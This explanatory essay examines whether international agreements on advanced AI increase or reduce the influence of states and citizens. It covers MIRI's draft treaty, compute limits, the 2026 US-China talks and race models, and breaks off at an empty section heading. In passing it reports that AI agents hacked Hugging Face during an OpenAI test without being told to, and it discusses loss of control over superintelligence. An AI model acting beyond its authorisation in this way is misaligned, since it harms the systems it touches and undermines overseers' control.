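# How international agreements on advanced AI affect the influence of states and citizens over its course

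## What an agreement on advanced AI is, and what counts as influence

An international agreement on advanced AI is a set of common rules that states accept for the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their planned successors. As of December 2026, no treaty caps how capable such systems may become, but governments have begun to discuss common rules, mainly because the harms they fear would cross borders. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, named three of these harms at the UN General Assembly in September: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse by rogue actors to make weapons of mass destruction, and wide political and economic disruption. Some proposals also address the later prospect of superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all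 mental work. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) more loosely, as its name for AI in general.

Much of the debate over a treaty on advanced AI concerns safety, but part of it concerns power. Supporters argue that a treaty would give governments and their citizens influence over a technology now steered by a few companies, most of them American or Chinese. Opponents reply that governments and citizens would lose influence to foreign governments or an international body. Others think the effect depends on who writes the rules and who holds the votes. Judging these claims requires knowing what a treaty might control, how binding it would be, and what counts as influence.

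### What a treaty could regulate

The limit discussed most often in proposals is on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. A treaty could forbid training runs above some ceiling, or require permission for them. The European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A fixed ceiling becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations.

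Chips are easier to count than operations. An AI chip of the class Nvidia sold in 2023 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If developers get 40 per cent of that in practice, 100,000 chips need about 35 days for the run just described and draw more than 100 megawatts. A site of that size is hard to hide, which is why many proposals would require states to register large stocks of chips and open data centres to inspectors.

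States already restrict access to chips without a treaty. The most advanced chip that China can buy under US licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November the US Commerce Department also tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Treaty drafters would face the same problem, since counting the chips inside a country's borders misses the computing power its companies rent abroad.

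Limits on research would apply at an earlier stage, to the methods themselves. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities. His *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) singles out recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Such a ban would be hard to police because ideas don't require physical infrastructure.

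Rules on deployment apply when a developer releases a system or an army puts it to use. They can require tests before release or reserve certain decisions for humans. They don't cover what happens earlier. In July, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test conducted by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A rule on deployment alone would not have covered that test.

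Each of these limits needs verification, a way for parties to check that the others comply. Defection is breaking the agreement, and a breakout is a secret advance meant to win a decisive lead. A compliant state's response window is the time it has to respond to a breakout before it loses its position. If a hidden project needs four months to succeed and inspectors would need six months to notice it, the window closes two months before they detect the project.

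A treaty may also contain a relaxation condition, which loosens its limits once agreed criteria are met, for instance once developers can demonstrate reliable control over a given class of system. Critics fear that a treaty without one could lead to lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations can no longer change. Supporters of a treaty also fear lock-in, but from a race to develop advanced AI in which the winner's advantage becomes permanent.

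### Treaties, framework conventions and voluntary accords

A binding agreement, or treaty, creates legal duties between the states that ratify it. A state ratifies a treaty by confirming it through its own constitutional procedures, often with a vote in parliament. Because no international police force enforces these duties, compliance depends on inspections, the threat that other states will stop complying too, and any penalties the parties have agreed on.

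A framework convention is also a treaty, but most of its demanding duties come later, in protocols that each state can accept or refuse. Garekar describes it as a broad treaty that lays down principles and sets up cooperative institutions, and offers the UN climate convention as a model. The United States, for example, ratified the climate convention of 1992 but stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for rich countries. A government that joins a framework convention therefore gives up little when it signs, and it can take part in negotiating the later rules. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is already a framework convention for AI, though it does not limit AI capabilities.

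A voluntary accord, declaration or leaders' understanding is a political promise. Governments can make or abandon one quickly, usually without asking a legislature. A government that breaks one damages its reputation and perhaps loses goodwill, but the other side has no legal claim against it. A voluntary accord with good verification may still restrain states more than a treaty that nobody checks.

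### Authority and influence

Formal authority is the legal right to decide a matter. Effective influence is how much an actor's decisions change the outcome. A small country has full authority over AI laboratories on its soil and can ban them, but if it has none, a ban would change almost nothing.

A state can gain influence while giving up authority, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a state bans dangerous AI alone. Nobody can overrule it, so it has complete authority, but the work continues elsewhere and the risk of a global catastrophe falls by only 1 percentage point. Now suppose that it joins a pact that can impose the ban on all members, which would cut the risk by 15 points. The members vote, and this state's vote decides the result one time in five. Its expected influence is the chance that its vote is decisive multiplied by the reduction in risk at stake: 1/5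 × 15 = 3 points. This is three times the influence it had when acting alone, although it can no longer decide by itself.

One in five is a plausible figure for a club of moderate size. With 17 members, a simple majority rule, and each of the other members as likely to vote yes as no, a single vote settles the matter 19.6 per cent of the time. The break-even point in the example is one time in fifteen, below which the state would have more influence alone. Voting rules can push it there. Make the agreement two-tier, meaning that some members have rights or votes denied to the rest, and give two great powers a veto: an ordinary member's vote in the same club of 17 then decides the result less than 5 per cent of the time, worth about 0.7 points. (Real governments vote in blocs rather than by coin toss, so these percentages are only a guide.)

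The 3 points in the example measure how much the outcome depends on the state's vote, not how much the state benefits from it. Four times in five the other members decide the outcome, and the pact may then act against the state's wishes. If its partners share its aims, the state gets the full 15 points even when its own vote made no difference, which the political theorist Brian Barry called luck, as distinct from power. If its partners want to permit a system that the state considers dangerous, the state gets nothing, and if the pact also forbids stricter national rules, it loses the 1 point it could have had alone. A state that wants to build the technology faces the opposite risk, since a majority can ban what it would have allowed.

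The example also assumes compliance. If cheating shrinks the cut in risk from 15 points to 5, the state's expected influence falls to 1 point, the same as it had by itself. That 1 point is its outside option, which is what a party gets if there is no agreement. The worse a government's outside option, the worse the terms it has reason to accept. Outside options differ widely. The United States and China can keep building. A middle power, a state that cannot match those two in AI but has something they need or value, can at least withhold it, but many states can do neither.

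Citizens' influence depends both on how far their government's position follows their wishes and on how far the outcome follows that position. Suppose, again with invented figures, that public opinion determines the decision on a national ban 60 per cent of the time, because parliament debates it publicly, but determines the government's vote inside the pact only 10 per cent of the time, because diplomats negotiate in private. Citizens then have 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points of influence over the national ban and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points through the pact, so they lose influence even though their state gains it. In this example, public opinion would have to determine the pact vote at least 20 per cent of the time for citizens not to lose influence.

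### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

At the United Nations, states have so far set up forums for discussing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, neither of which can impose duties on anyone: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting of governments and other interested groups. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

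The panel has nonetheless taken a sharper tone. Aguirre reports that on 21 September 2026, with the recent Hugging Face hack in mind, it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic (another leading developer) and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

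Finland and Norway led a statement the same week. Garekar counts over 20 signatory countries and the European Union, while Aguirre counts 22 countries. The signatories want governments to replace companies' self-regulation with binding international oversight of frontier models (the most capable ones). The statement is not binding, and the United States, China and India are not among its backers. The signatories have full authority over their own territory but little direct control over the laboratories that worry them most. Whether they can turn their numbers into influence depends on what they can offer or withhold, which a declaration does not change.

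Singapore, one of the signatories, went further on 26 September, when Balakrishnan urged the General Assembly to look at every option, among them a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He was asking states to consider a convention, which is well short of drafting one. He also said that it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for the companies, so the convention he had in mind would govern development rather than stop it.

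He cited two existing organizations as models for a possible new institution, and they differ greatly in how intrusive they are. The International Telecommunication Union coordinates technical standards and radio frequencies, while the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants. He said that any lasting approach must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models or the most money. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework in his UN address. The United States rejects any international scheme to govern AI, so a convention would lack the country where most frontier developers work.

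US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in May to open talks on AI, the first under this US administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. The summit that followed in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but it produced a standing dialogue and a plan for a channel for each government to alert the other to serious AI incidents.

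The two governments described even this modest result differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the American text with the Chinese one, which uses "AI" throughout.

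The incident channel remains mostly a plan. In September, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it. By 17 November, public statements still did not make clear who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That same week, the US broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational and that senior officials were contacting each other directly instead. A working channel could give officials some hours or days more to respond to an incident, but it would not limit what either country builds.

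Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would work on ways to warn each other of safety problems and to share methods for testing advanced systems. On 20 November, he instead announced in a television interview with CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

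Bessent's wording leaves the scope open. In the remarks that AsiaOne quotes, he speaks first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the opening of a campaign. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

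The Chinese account is even vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, says Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. It does not mention military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the meeting as a whole produced no major breakthrough.

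On this evidence, the two presidents reached only a spoken understanding in Shenzhen. Its scope is uncertain, and it falls well short of even a published voluntary agreement. It may still matter if military planners on both sides act on it, but a legislator or voter who wanted to hold either president to the promise would have no text to cite.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the US and Chinese governments had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. It is not publicly clear what, if anything, that round produced. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff issues still unresolved.

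## The view that a binding agreement gives states and citizens more influence

By the end of 2026, US and Chinese diplomacy had produced a dialogue and a spoken understanding, but companies still decided how powerful to make their next AI systems. Supporters of a binding agreement argue that governments could take over that decision if they acted together. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that wants to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. The treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which argues that developers who fear a catastrophe are stuck in a collective action problem, because each has reason to continue while the others do, even if all of them would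 rather stop.

Put in terms of influence, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A government may prefer AI development to slow down, or to stop short of superintelligence, provided that other countries stop too.
2. No government can bring this about alone, because developers elsewhere would carry on.
3. If enough states sign an agreement and keep it, development slows or stops everywhere that matters.
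4. A government that can sign such an agreement can therefore choose an outcome that was previously out of its reach, and it can still refuse to sign.
5. A government that can choose among more outcomes has more influence over what happens.

On this view, the chance to make a binding agreement gives governments more influence, and gives citizens more influence to the extent that their governments act on their wishes.

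Scher and colleagues support the claim about acting alone with rough estimates. If the United States paused by itself, they think, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but no one else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Six months is of little use to a government that shares their view that the safety problem could take decades to solve. A country without leading developers can't gain even that much time by pausing alone.

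On this view, a treaty gives a government more influence because it adds a possible outcome, even though a government that signs gives up the right to build advanced AI and so has fewer lawful actions. Without a treaty, a government can choose only whether its own companies join the race, whereas a treaty makes it possible to have no race.

### Schelling on the power to make promises

The idea that an actor can gain by giving up freedom is much older than the debate about AI. The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In 1993, Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it at work in negotiations over American aid to Europe.

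Schelling's main example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Governments can do something similar. If Congress has fixed the US position by law and will not meet again in time to change it, the other side knows that American negotiators can't give way.

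In these examples, one side binds itself to get a larger share at the other's expense. The case for an AI treaty relies more on Schelling's discussion of promises later in the same essay. He pointed out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. This burden allows them to borrow, because nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be sued.

He illustrated this with a game in which two players can each secure a mediocre result alone. Both would do better by cooperating, but each would do better still by cheating while the other cooperates. When they must move at the same time, they can reach the better result only if both can make enforceable promises. A government in an AI race is in a similar position if it would stop when its rival stopped. Inspections that expose cheating give the rival a reason to believe that government's promise, just as the right to be sued gives others a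 reason to believe a company's.

### The *Wimbledon* judgment

An international court ruled a century ago, in a dispute over a ship, that a state does not surrender its sovereignty, its supreme legal authority over its own affairs, by signing a treaty. Opponents of treaties often say that it does.

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the Kiel Canal open to the ships of every country at peace with it. On 21 March 1921 the canal's traffic director turned away the British steamship *Wimbledon*, which was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores to the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and it argued that it could not have signed away its rights as a neutral because they were an essential part of its sovereignty.

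In *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany and said that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by promising in a treaty to do something or not to do it. "The right of entering into international engagements", the judges wrote, "is an attribute of State sovereignty." They also acknowledged that Germany had to accept an important limit on how it used its rights over the Kiel Canal, and that a court should read such a clause narrowly when its meaning is in doubt.

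The judgment is good evidence that a state exercises its formal authority when it signs a treaty, but it doesn't establish that the state gains influence by signing. The history of the treaty in this case, the Treaty of Versailles, suggests that a state can do the first without the second. The victorious powers wrote the treaty and Germany signed it under threat of renewed war, so Germany used its sovereign right to make treaties to accept terms it had hardly any part in choosing.

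### What MIRI would have states sign

The table condenses MIRI's *Summary* of the draft's fifteen articles. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, is the draft's standard for measuring all other chips.

| Article | What the parties would accept |
|---|---|
| I | A ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, which each state also enforces within its jurisdiction |
| II | Definitions, including the compute thresholds |
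| III | A Coalition Technical Body to run the agreement, under an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China |
| IV | No training run above 10²⁴ operations, and no further training of an existing model above 10²³; approval and monitoring of runs above 10²² |
| V | Transfer of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to a monitored site |
| VI | Monitoring of chip factories and of chip sales |
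| VII | Checks on what the chips are doing, and closure of sites where inspectors cannot tell |
| VIII | Limits on research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier |
| IX | A national agency in each state to enforce the research limits |
| X | Intelligence sharing, protection for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections |
| XI | A duty to answer another party's inquiry within five days |
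| XII | Sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on sites that are developing superintelligence |
| XIII | Secure testing of new models, to keep the thresholds up to date |
| XIV | Rules for amendment, and a review conference every three years |
| XV | Withdrawal after 12 months' notice |

The training ceiling is very low by current standards, at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, used about four and five times the permitted amount of training compute. Companies could keep running such models but could not train new ones of the same size. MIRI's team chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025)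 compared the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. At 40 per cent of their top speed, sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, which makes a secret violation on a permitted cluster impractical. But the same chips could pass 10²² operations in about 18 days, so at that level inspectors would depend heavily on owners to report what they were doing.

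Restrictions on research are the most unusual part of the draft. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations to reach would take 10²⁴ about two years later, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough. The draft would therefore forbid or control some research, including work on much more efficient training methods, while permitting narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Its drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, which would help inspectors, but Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

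Schelling's essay helps explain why the draft regulates chips so closely when its real target is superintelligence. He noted that when nobody can observe whether a party has kept its promise, the parties may have to base the bargain on something they can observe. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence. He also suggested that distrustful parties divide a large bargain into small ones, so that each can test the other's good faith with little at stake.

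MIRI proposes much the same for the United States and China. The two governments would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then set up secure channels and warn each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits that both could verify. The alert channel that the two governments planned in September 2026 resembles part of the second step.

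### From companies to governments

As Scher pointed out in his talk, governments own the world's nuclear weapons, but private companies build most advanced AI. So while a nuclear arms treaty mainly obliges governments to restrain themselves, MIRI's treaty would oblige them to restrain companies.

At present a company's managers decide, within national law, how large a model to train and when to start. Under Article IV, a company planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show its code and data to the Coalition Technical Body and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The technical body could halt the run later if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs above that ceiling would be banned unless the body granted an exception for something like medical technology.

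*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related proposal, gives the same decisions to a wider group of states. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft has the same training ceilings but creates an international agency in which each member state has one vote on overall policy. The agency would review proposed training runs, and a company could go ahead if it heard nothing within 30 days. The drafters say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration.

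Governments don't need a treaty to regulate companies at home. Congress, for example, could cap training runs in the United States by ordinary law. The usual objection is that rivals would benefit. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A treaty that China also kept would answer this objection, making it easier for a government to use authority it already has.

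Supporters argue that an agreement would give citizens more influence because very few people might otherwise be in charge. Scher and colleagues expect that, without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company could control the system, they write, power over it would rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". They accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but consider this the smaller danger, since a halt would give societies time to decide who should control such a system. The figure of one to ten is a guess about a future company, but it fits the way firms work today, since a handful of executives whom voters cannot remove can approve a training run.

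Opinion polls offer some evidence that citizens want a halt, at least in the United States. A poll by Aguirre's campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, found that 64 per cent of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. But people who agree with that statement would not necessarily accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

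### When the added choice is real

The argument depends on states wanting compatible things. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when they would, using a game-theoretic model of two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, how certain the technology is, and above all how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute.

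The model produces four situations, and a treaty would add something different in each:

- **Safe Harmony:** Both states fear catastrophe so much that each would pause whatever the other did. A treaty adds little.
- **Trust:** Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each is afraid of pausing alone. The added-choice argument fits this situation best.
- **Preemption:** Both race, because fear of the rival outweighs fear of catastrophe. Some of these cases have the structure of Schelling's game, so enforceable promises would help. In the others, at least one state actually prefers the race.
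- **Subversion:** The leading state pauses, and the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake. The weaker state has no reason to sign unless someone compensates it.

In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and the leader remains the most likely winner. Scher and colleagues, however, concede that their draft agreement for MIRI would give up the American lead.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leading state has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, and that it values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and a treaty that freezes both sides at 0.5. With a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, minus 0.15 times the harm from a catastrophe. The leader should prefer the treaty only if it considers a catastrophe more than 1.2 times as bad as victory is good. If it puts the risk at 2 per cent, the catastrophe has to be about 14 times as bad. Human extinction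 would presumably be bad enough in both cases, but a government that expects only a serious accident might reasonably refuse the treaty. The weaker state, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, prefers the treaty even if it sees no risk of catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues think that the conditions for a moratorium are limited at present but improving, and they cite open letters from researchers and surveys of the public. These are evidence that concern has spread, but they provide little evidence of what the leaders of the United States and China prefer. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Technical progress could both help and hinder a moratorium. It may increase fear of losing control, but in the model, states race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible.

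Even when states want the same thing, a government that stops AI development while its rival continues in secret loses its place in the race without getting a joint pause, and is worse off than if it had never signed. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, which in turn depends on whether inspectors would detect cheating in time.

The freedom to refuse is also less secure than the argument assumes. Schelling noted that being unable to make a binding promise can protect people. With a secret ballot, a voter can't prove how he voted, so he can't sell his vote or be forced to deliver it. Similarly, a state that is able to sign a treaty can be pressured into signing. Scher and colleagues would use economic sanctions where other incentives fail, and the draft that accompanies the book would deny non-members any AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. Under such measures,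 a government that wanted a pause all along would lose nothing, but one that preferred to stay out and keep its chips would lose that option.

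## The view that a binding agreement takes influence away

The United States is the most powerful government that would rather stay out of such a treaty. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave its reasons to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and urged other governments to do the same for their own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* also quotes him as saying that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future.

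On this view, a binding agreement makes AI rules less accountable to voters. If Congress passes a bad AI law, American voters can remove the members who supported it, and a new Congress can repeal it. But they can replace only one of the many governments behind an international body that makes a bad rule. They lose influence even if the body is competent and means well, because they can no longer correct its mistakes by themselves.

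Kratsios also opposed steps that might lead to such a body. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", Anews reported. Singapore's call for a framework convention three days later shows how that drift could happen. The convention's institutions would already exist by the time the demanding protocols arrived, and governments that refused to go further would look like holdouts.

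Kratsios had made a broader version of the argument in New Delhi in February, when he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He defined AI sovereignty as owning and using the best technology for one's own citizens, and offered American exports as the way to get it.

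The argument is strongest for the United States. Most frontier developers work there, so Congress could change how they build AI, and a treaty would put that power at risk. A parliament in a country without such developers can regulate how its citizens use AI but not how OpenAI trains it. Buying American systems doesn't give it that power, and makes the country dependent on suppliers that answer to the US government. At the same meeting, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of a "quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, though China has its own systems to promote.

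Kratsios's preference for local rules also has limits at home. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) records that in January he defended President Trump's order seeking to block US state AI laws. He could fairly reply that Californians elect members of Congress and nobody elects the UN, but that would make elections, rather than closeness to the people affected, the test of who should make the rules.

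UN officials deny that they want to regulate AI. After a similar speech by Kratsios in September 2025, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said that its plans were "not top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign states, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. His description is accurate for the scientific panel and the dialogue that the General Assembly has created, but it would not be for a treaty like MIRI's.

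### Treaties without a regulator

A binding agreement doesn't need a central regulator. The United States and China could agree to the same limit on training runs, enact it through their own legislatures and inspect each other's data centres. Congress would then have written the American rule, and the United States could withdraw if China cheated. Most of what Kratsios said about accountability does not apply to such a pact, though it applies fully to MIRI's draft, under which international authorities would have to approve and monitor even a medium-sized training run by an American company.

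The US government does accept some cooperation. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Kratsios told the Council that governments should share best practices. In June, a State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms,'* (2026) reports that the administration's main complaint about global standards is that adversaries such as Russia and China could shape them.

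None of this cooperation would limit what American companies build, however, and Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause. A treaty without a regulator would therefore answer his point about accountability but not his objection to a pause. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, defended the same position in October, arguing that adversaries would carry on if the United States slowed down. He also discussed independent audits and existing liability law as ways to hold companies to account at home, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. His argument about adversaries counts against the United States slowing down alone, but it counts against a treaty only if those adversaries would break it.

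### The case against any binding limit

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that a binding agreement would take influence away. Keegan McBride is a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. They welcome dialogue on AI safety but oppose any formally binding constraint on American AI, whether or not an international body enforces it.

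Proponents of this view argue that countries that control AI and its supply chains will gain economic and military power, and that the United States stands to gain the most. Many governments that build no advanced AI still want a say in how others build it, and a treaty would give them one by reducing American influence. This is a good reason for an American official to be wary, but it has little force for anyone else, since other countries would gain the influence the United States lost.

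People disagree about what makes an AI system "safe" or "fair", even within one country, so if a treaty requires safe AI, somebody has to decide what "safe" means. McBride and Thierer fear that limits on AI could unintentionally become limits on speech and knowledge, and that other countries might press the United States to give up some of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

These worries apply more to broad conventions on AI and human rights than to a limit on computing power, because inspectors can count operations without agreeing on what fairness means. American courts also offer some protection, since a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot free the government from the Constitution. But a limit on research, such as the one MIRI proposes, would restrict what scientists may publish.

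McBride and Thierer also doubt that an agreement on AI could be verified. Nuclear weapons need rare, expensive or bulky components, which inspectors can watch for. Training advanced AI is also expensive, but they expect that to change quickly. Checking a system properly would require deep access to models, data and code, and they think it highly unlikely that anyone would grant it, given commercial competition and national security interests. They also note that companies had refused to give the first government safety institutes early access. Companies have since become more willing. In a September 2026 accord with the White House, the leading American developers agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, though admitting Chinese inspectors would be a much larger step.

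The last step in the argument is that rivals will cheat. McBride and Thierer write that states break their legal commitments when their security is at stake, and that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". On this view, the United States would keep its promise while others used the time to catch up or overtake it. This asymmetry is plausible, because journalists, courts and whistleblowers would make a violation harder to hide in the United States than in China.

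"Never" is too strong, though. The Soviet Union destroyed its medium-range missiles under a 1987 treaty while American inspectors watched. McBride and Thierer mention that China refused to sign a non-binding text on military AI, but this is weak evidence that it is willing to cheat, because a government that planned to ignore its promises would have had little reason to refuse.

How much the risk of cheating should count depends on the danger a treaty would reduce. Take again the leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning, which values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and a treaty at 0.5, and suppose it values catastrophe at −5. If racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 5 = −0.07. If the rival secretly breaks the treaty and wins, the leader gains nothing and again faces a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, so that outcome is worth −0.75. The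 leader should sign as long as it puts the chance of successful cheating below about 46 per cent.

With a 2 per cent risk, racing is worth 0.68, and the leader should refuse even a treaty that it knows everyone will keep. McBride and Thierer's view is closer to this second case. They cite research indicating that AI is unlikely to create new nuclear or biological threats, and they treat the end of the world as hypothetical. They were writing in January 2025, eighteen months before AI agents hacked Hugging Face without being told to. That incident was far from a catastrophe, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss.

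### Surveillance and authoritarian control

Governments would have to enforce a limit on AI against their own citizens as well as each other. In the proposal by Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Officials would interview researchers to check that they were not working on forbidden topics. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to large clusters, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls on the chips.

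Opponents fear that a government or an international body could use such powers against its critics. Kratsios said in New Delhi that worries about risk become excuses for centralization, which raises the danger of "tyrannical control".

Few private individuals would notice the inspections at first, since the draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100 chips. But if training methods kept improving threefold each year, keeping the same protection would require lowering the limit to about five chips after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their proposed ban on some research would heavily burden a small group of specialists so that governments need not monitor millions of computer owners. If researchers evaded the ban, governments would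 face pressure to monitor those owners as well.

Scher and colleagues consider such abuse a smaller danger than a superintelligence controlled by a few people. They suggest limiting the abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control among several states. They point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

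The precedents make it plausible that a democracy can survive such powers, but they are no evidence that governments use those powers well. The comparison with the present course also assumes that someone will soon be able to build and control a superintelligence. The surveillance achieves much less if nobody can build one for decades. If someone builds one that nobody can control, tyranny is no longer the main danger, and the case for the treaty depends on preventing extinction.

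The suggested safeguards would work best in democracies, where people need them least, because judges and journalists there can hold an agency to a narrow mandate. In an authoritarian state, the treaty would give the government a respectable reason to keep monitoring its computer scientists, although it could do so without a treaty.

A pact without a central body would require most of the same domestic surveillance, because each state would still have to find its own chips. But it would avoid the danger of a single authority collecting sensitive information from every member. In MIRI's draft, only the United States and China would govern that authority at first, so one of the two governments in charge would be authoritarian. This concern is separate from how many votes other states should have.

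### Rules that favour the largest companies

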